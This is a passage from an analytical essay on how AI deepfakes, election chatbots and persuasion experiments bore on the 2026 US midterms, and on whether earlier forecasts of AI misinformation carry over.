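A list of losing candidates cannot establish Wright's inference that the advertisements "clearly didn't resonate". Democrats did well across the country, so Republicans in close races tended to lose whether or not they used AI. Lee would have lost even if the yoga advertisement had gained him two points. To measure the effect, researchers would need to show the advertisements to randomly chosen voters or compare similar places where different numbers of people saw them. The results rule out only the boldest forecasts, in which whoever produced a flood of fakes would win.

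CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* (2026) agrees that the vote was unaffected, but quotes experts who think the real harm may lie in deeper divisions and weaker trust. Nate Persily, a law professor at Stanford University, had made a similar point before the election in Walker (2026), *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*, arguing that the main danger was people dismissing genuine material as fake rather than being fooled. Chesney and Citron had described this effect, the "liar's dividend," years earlier.

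Trust is easier to check than the experts' comments imply. Gallup and Pew both found that Americans' trust in the news rose in the year to September 2026, while AI advertising was growing fast. The rise probably had nothing to do with deepfakes. Both surveys came before the last two months of the campaign, and neither included a question about whether people doubt genuine videos. Until pollsters ask that question repeatedly, the claim that AI has worn away trust remains a forecast.

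### What chatbots told voters

Chatbots gave voters another way to encounter false information, which earlier forecasters had not foreseen. In a Pew survey of October 2026, 8% of American adults said they had used a chatbot for information about the election. Many more encountered AI without seeking it out. In a survey by the American Association of Political Consultants Foundation, about two in five voters had received election details in an AI summary at the top of search results, according to *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) from Xinhua, China's state news agency. Only 1% called AI their most credible source.

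*What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) summarises research that academics presented just before the vote. Jonathan Nagler of New York University examined two collections of chatbot conversations and found that between 5% and 18% of queries were political. People asked for facts, such as the date of an election, much more often than they asked whom to vote for. Kevin Greene of Princeton University tested chatbots' answers to questions about voter eligibility and when, where and how to vote, and found that about 92% to 95% were accurate. Accuracy was consistently lower in Spanish than in English or Chinese.

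An error rate of 5% to 8%, though small for a casual question, is large for an official notice. These errors can occur without anyone intending to mislead, so forecasts about malicious use would not cover them.

The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, tested whether chatbots would repeat common election falsehoods, such as claims of rigged voting machines. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the chatbots consistently disputed these falsehoods. But most could not recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had produced it themselves, so a voter who used a chatbot to check a suspicious video would often have learned nothing. Gartner's 2017 prediction that the creation of fake content would outpace its detection still holds in this respect.

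Ahmed also describes an Iranian operation that OpenAI reported in October 2026. The operatives used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and write articles under their names. They tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized news outlets around the world, and some legitimate outlets published them. Researchers who rely on lists of untrustworthy websites would miss such stories, so if this method spreads, the browsing records could show falling exposure while actual exposure rises.

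### Experiments on chatbots and political persuasion

Experiments published in 2025 show that chatbots set up to persuade can change political opinions. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), participants talked with a chatbot that argued for one of the main candidates before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. In the American experiment, with about 2,300 people, the chatbot that supported Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. This was about four times the estimated effect of traditional advertisements in the 2016 and 2020 elections. In Canada and Poland, voters who opposed the chatbot's candidate moved by about ten points.

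*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) was a larger study that tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and instructions about how to argue added up to 27%. Tailoring the arguments to the individual had a much smaller effect. The models were most persuasive when they filled their answers with factual claims, and the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

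The result on tailoring supports one of the arguments that Simon, Altay and Mercier made in 2023. The general result weakens their case, because conversation persuaded people better than the static messages behind most earlier evidence on political persuasion. The link between persuasion and inaccuracy is especially relevant to misinformation, because a campaign that trains a chatbot only to persuade people may also make it mislead them without intending to.

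These studies measure how much a chatbot can change the views of someone who has agreed to discuss politics with it. They do not measure how much chatbots have changed opinion outside the laboratory, which also depends on how many people have such conversations and which side the chatbot takes. If the 8% of Americans who asked a chatbot about the 2026 election had all talked to one that argued for the same party, and each had moved by 3.9 points, the average shift across all adults would have been 0.3 points on the 100-point scale. The real figure was almost certainly much lower, since most people asked for facts and companies do not sell their general chatbots as campaign tools. The estimate would be much larger, though, if half the public came to rely on chatbots and a company or government changed what the chatbots argued.

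### Does the older record carry over?

One reason to think the record of earlier predictions applies to the new forecasts is that the two are so similar. Organisers still invite people who work on technology, ask them about broad changes and publish the share who chose each answer. Journalists still report those shares and the most vivid warnings. A month before the midterms, The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026) noted that 2024 was supposed to have been the "first AI election", then gave the same kind of warning for 2026. Like most warnings before the 2020 election, it described what AI "could" do.

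Simon, Altay and Mercier, and Kapoor and Narayanan, give a reason to expect AI misinformation to follow the same pattern as earlier kinds. If people's appetite for false stories limits how much they consume, producing those stories more cheaply will not change much, whatever the technology. The same reasoning would have led forecasters to expect Russian trolls, fake news sites and the first deepfakes to reach fewer people than the headlines suggested, and the records mostly confirm that. It would also have led to quite accurate forecasts for the 2026 midterms.

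Others argue that past predictions failed because of conditions that no longer hold. The R Street Institute, an American think tank, agreed early in 2026 that AI had affected the 2024 elections far less than people feared, but thought that rapid improvement in the tools could make 2026 the year of real harm. Hwang doubted deepfakes in 2020 because they required footage, skilled staff and expensive processors, and those obstacles have largely gone. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee who became a critic of the company, told Xinhua that an information operation can now have a "quality that was impossible in 2016" at very low cost.

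Two other restraints on campaigns' use of AI have weakened. The American Prospect reports that in 2024 voters could often spot AI images by details such as hands with too many fingers, and that campaigns feared a backlash if they used the tools. By 2026 a national party committee had published a lifelike fake of an opponent. Republican strategists told Javaid that campaigns were still learning how to use AI in advertisements and had much left to try.

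The deepfake forecasts are the strongest evidence against assuming that past overestimates will continue. People who expected deepfakes in American campaigns were wrong in 2018 and 2020, and Keir Giles's view that they were the dog that never barked looked sound. Then spending on AI advertisements rose more than 3,000-fold between two election cycles. Someone who had used the record up to 2024 to forecast 2026 would have badly underestimated how many AI advertisements there would be. Experts and superforecasters have also underestimated what AI systems can do.

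These forecasts are about supply and ability, but the case for alarm also depends on people believing the fakes and acting on them. Better tools have so far made less difference to whether people do. Deepfakes were scarce in 2020 and plentiful in 2026, but no one found evidence in either year that they had changed an election result. The older record is therefore most relevant to forecasts that fakes in people's feeds will soon swing elections, which have failed or lacked support both before and after deepfakes became common.

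The argument about readers' appetite for false stories carries over less well to chatbots, since it assumes that readers choose those stories because they want them. A person who asks a chatbot where to vote, or which candidate would lower the cost of medicine, wants a true answer and may have no reason to doubt a false one. The Iranian stories in legitimate newspapers raise the same problem. No forecaster between 2004 and 2020 was scored on anything like this, so their errors give little guidance about the size or direction of the effect.

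The remaining claim is that the harm is late. That may be true, as it was of the supply of deepfakes, but the claim is only useful with a date. R Street's date was 2026, and Wright already looks ahead to better fakes in 2028. Neither says how large an effect would confirm the forecast, so if little happens in the 2028 election, the same warning could be repeated for 2030.
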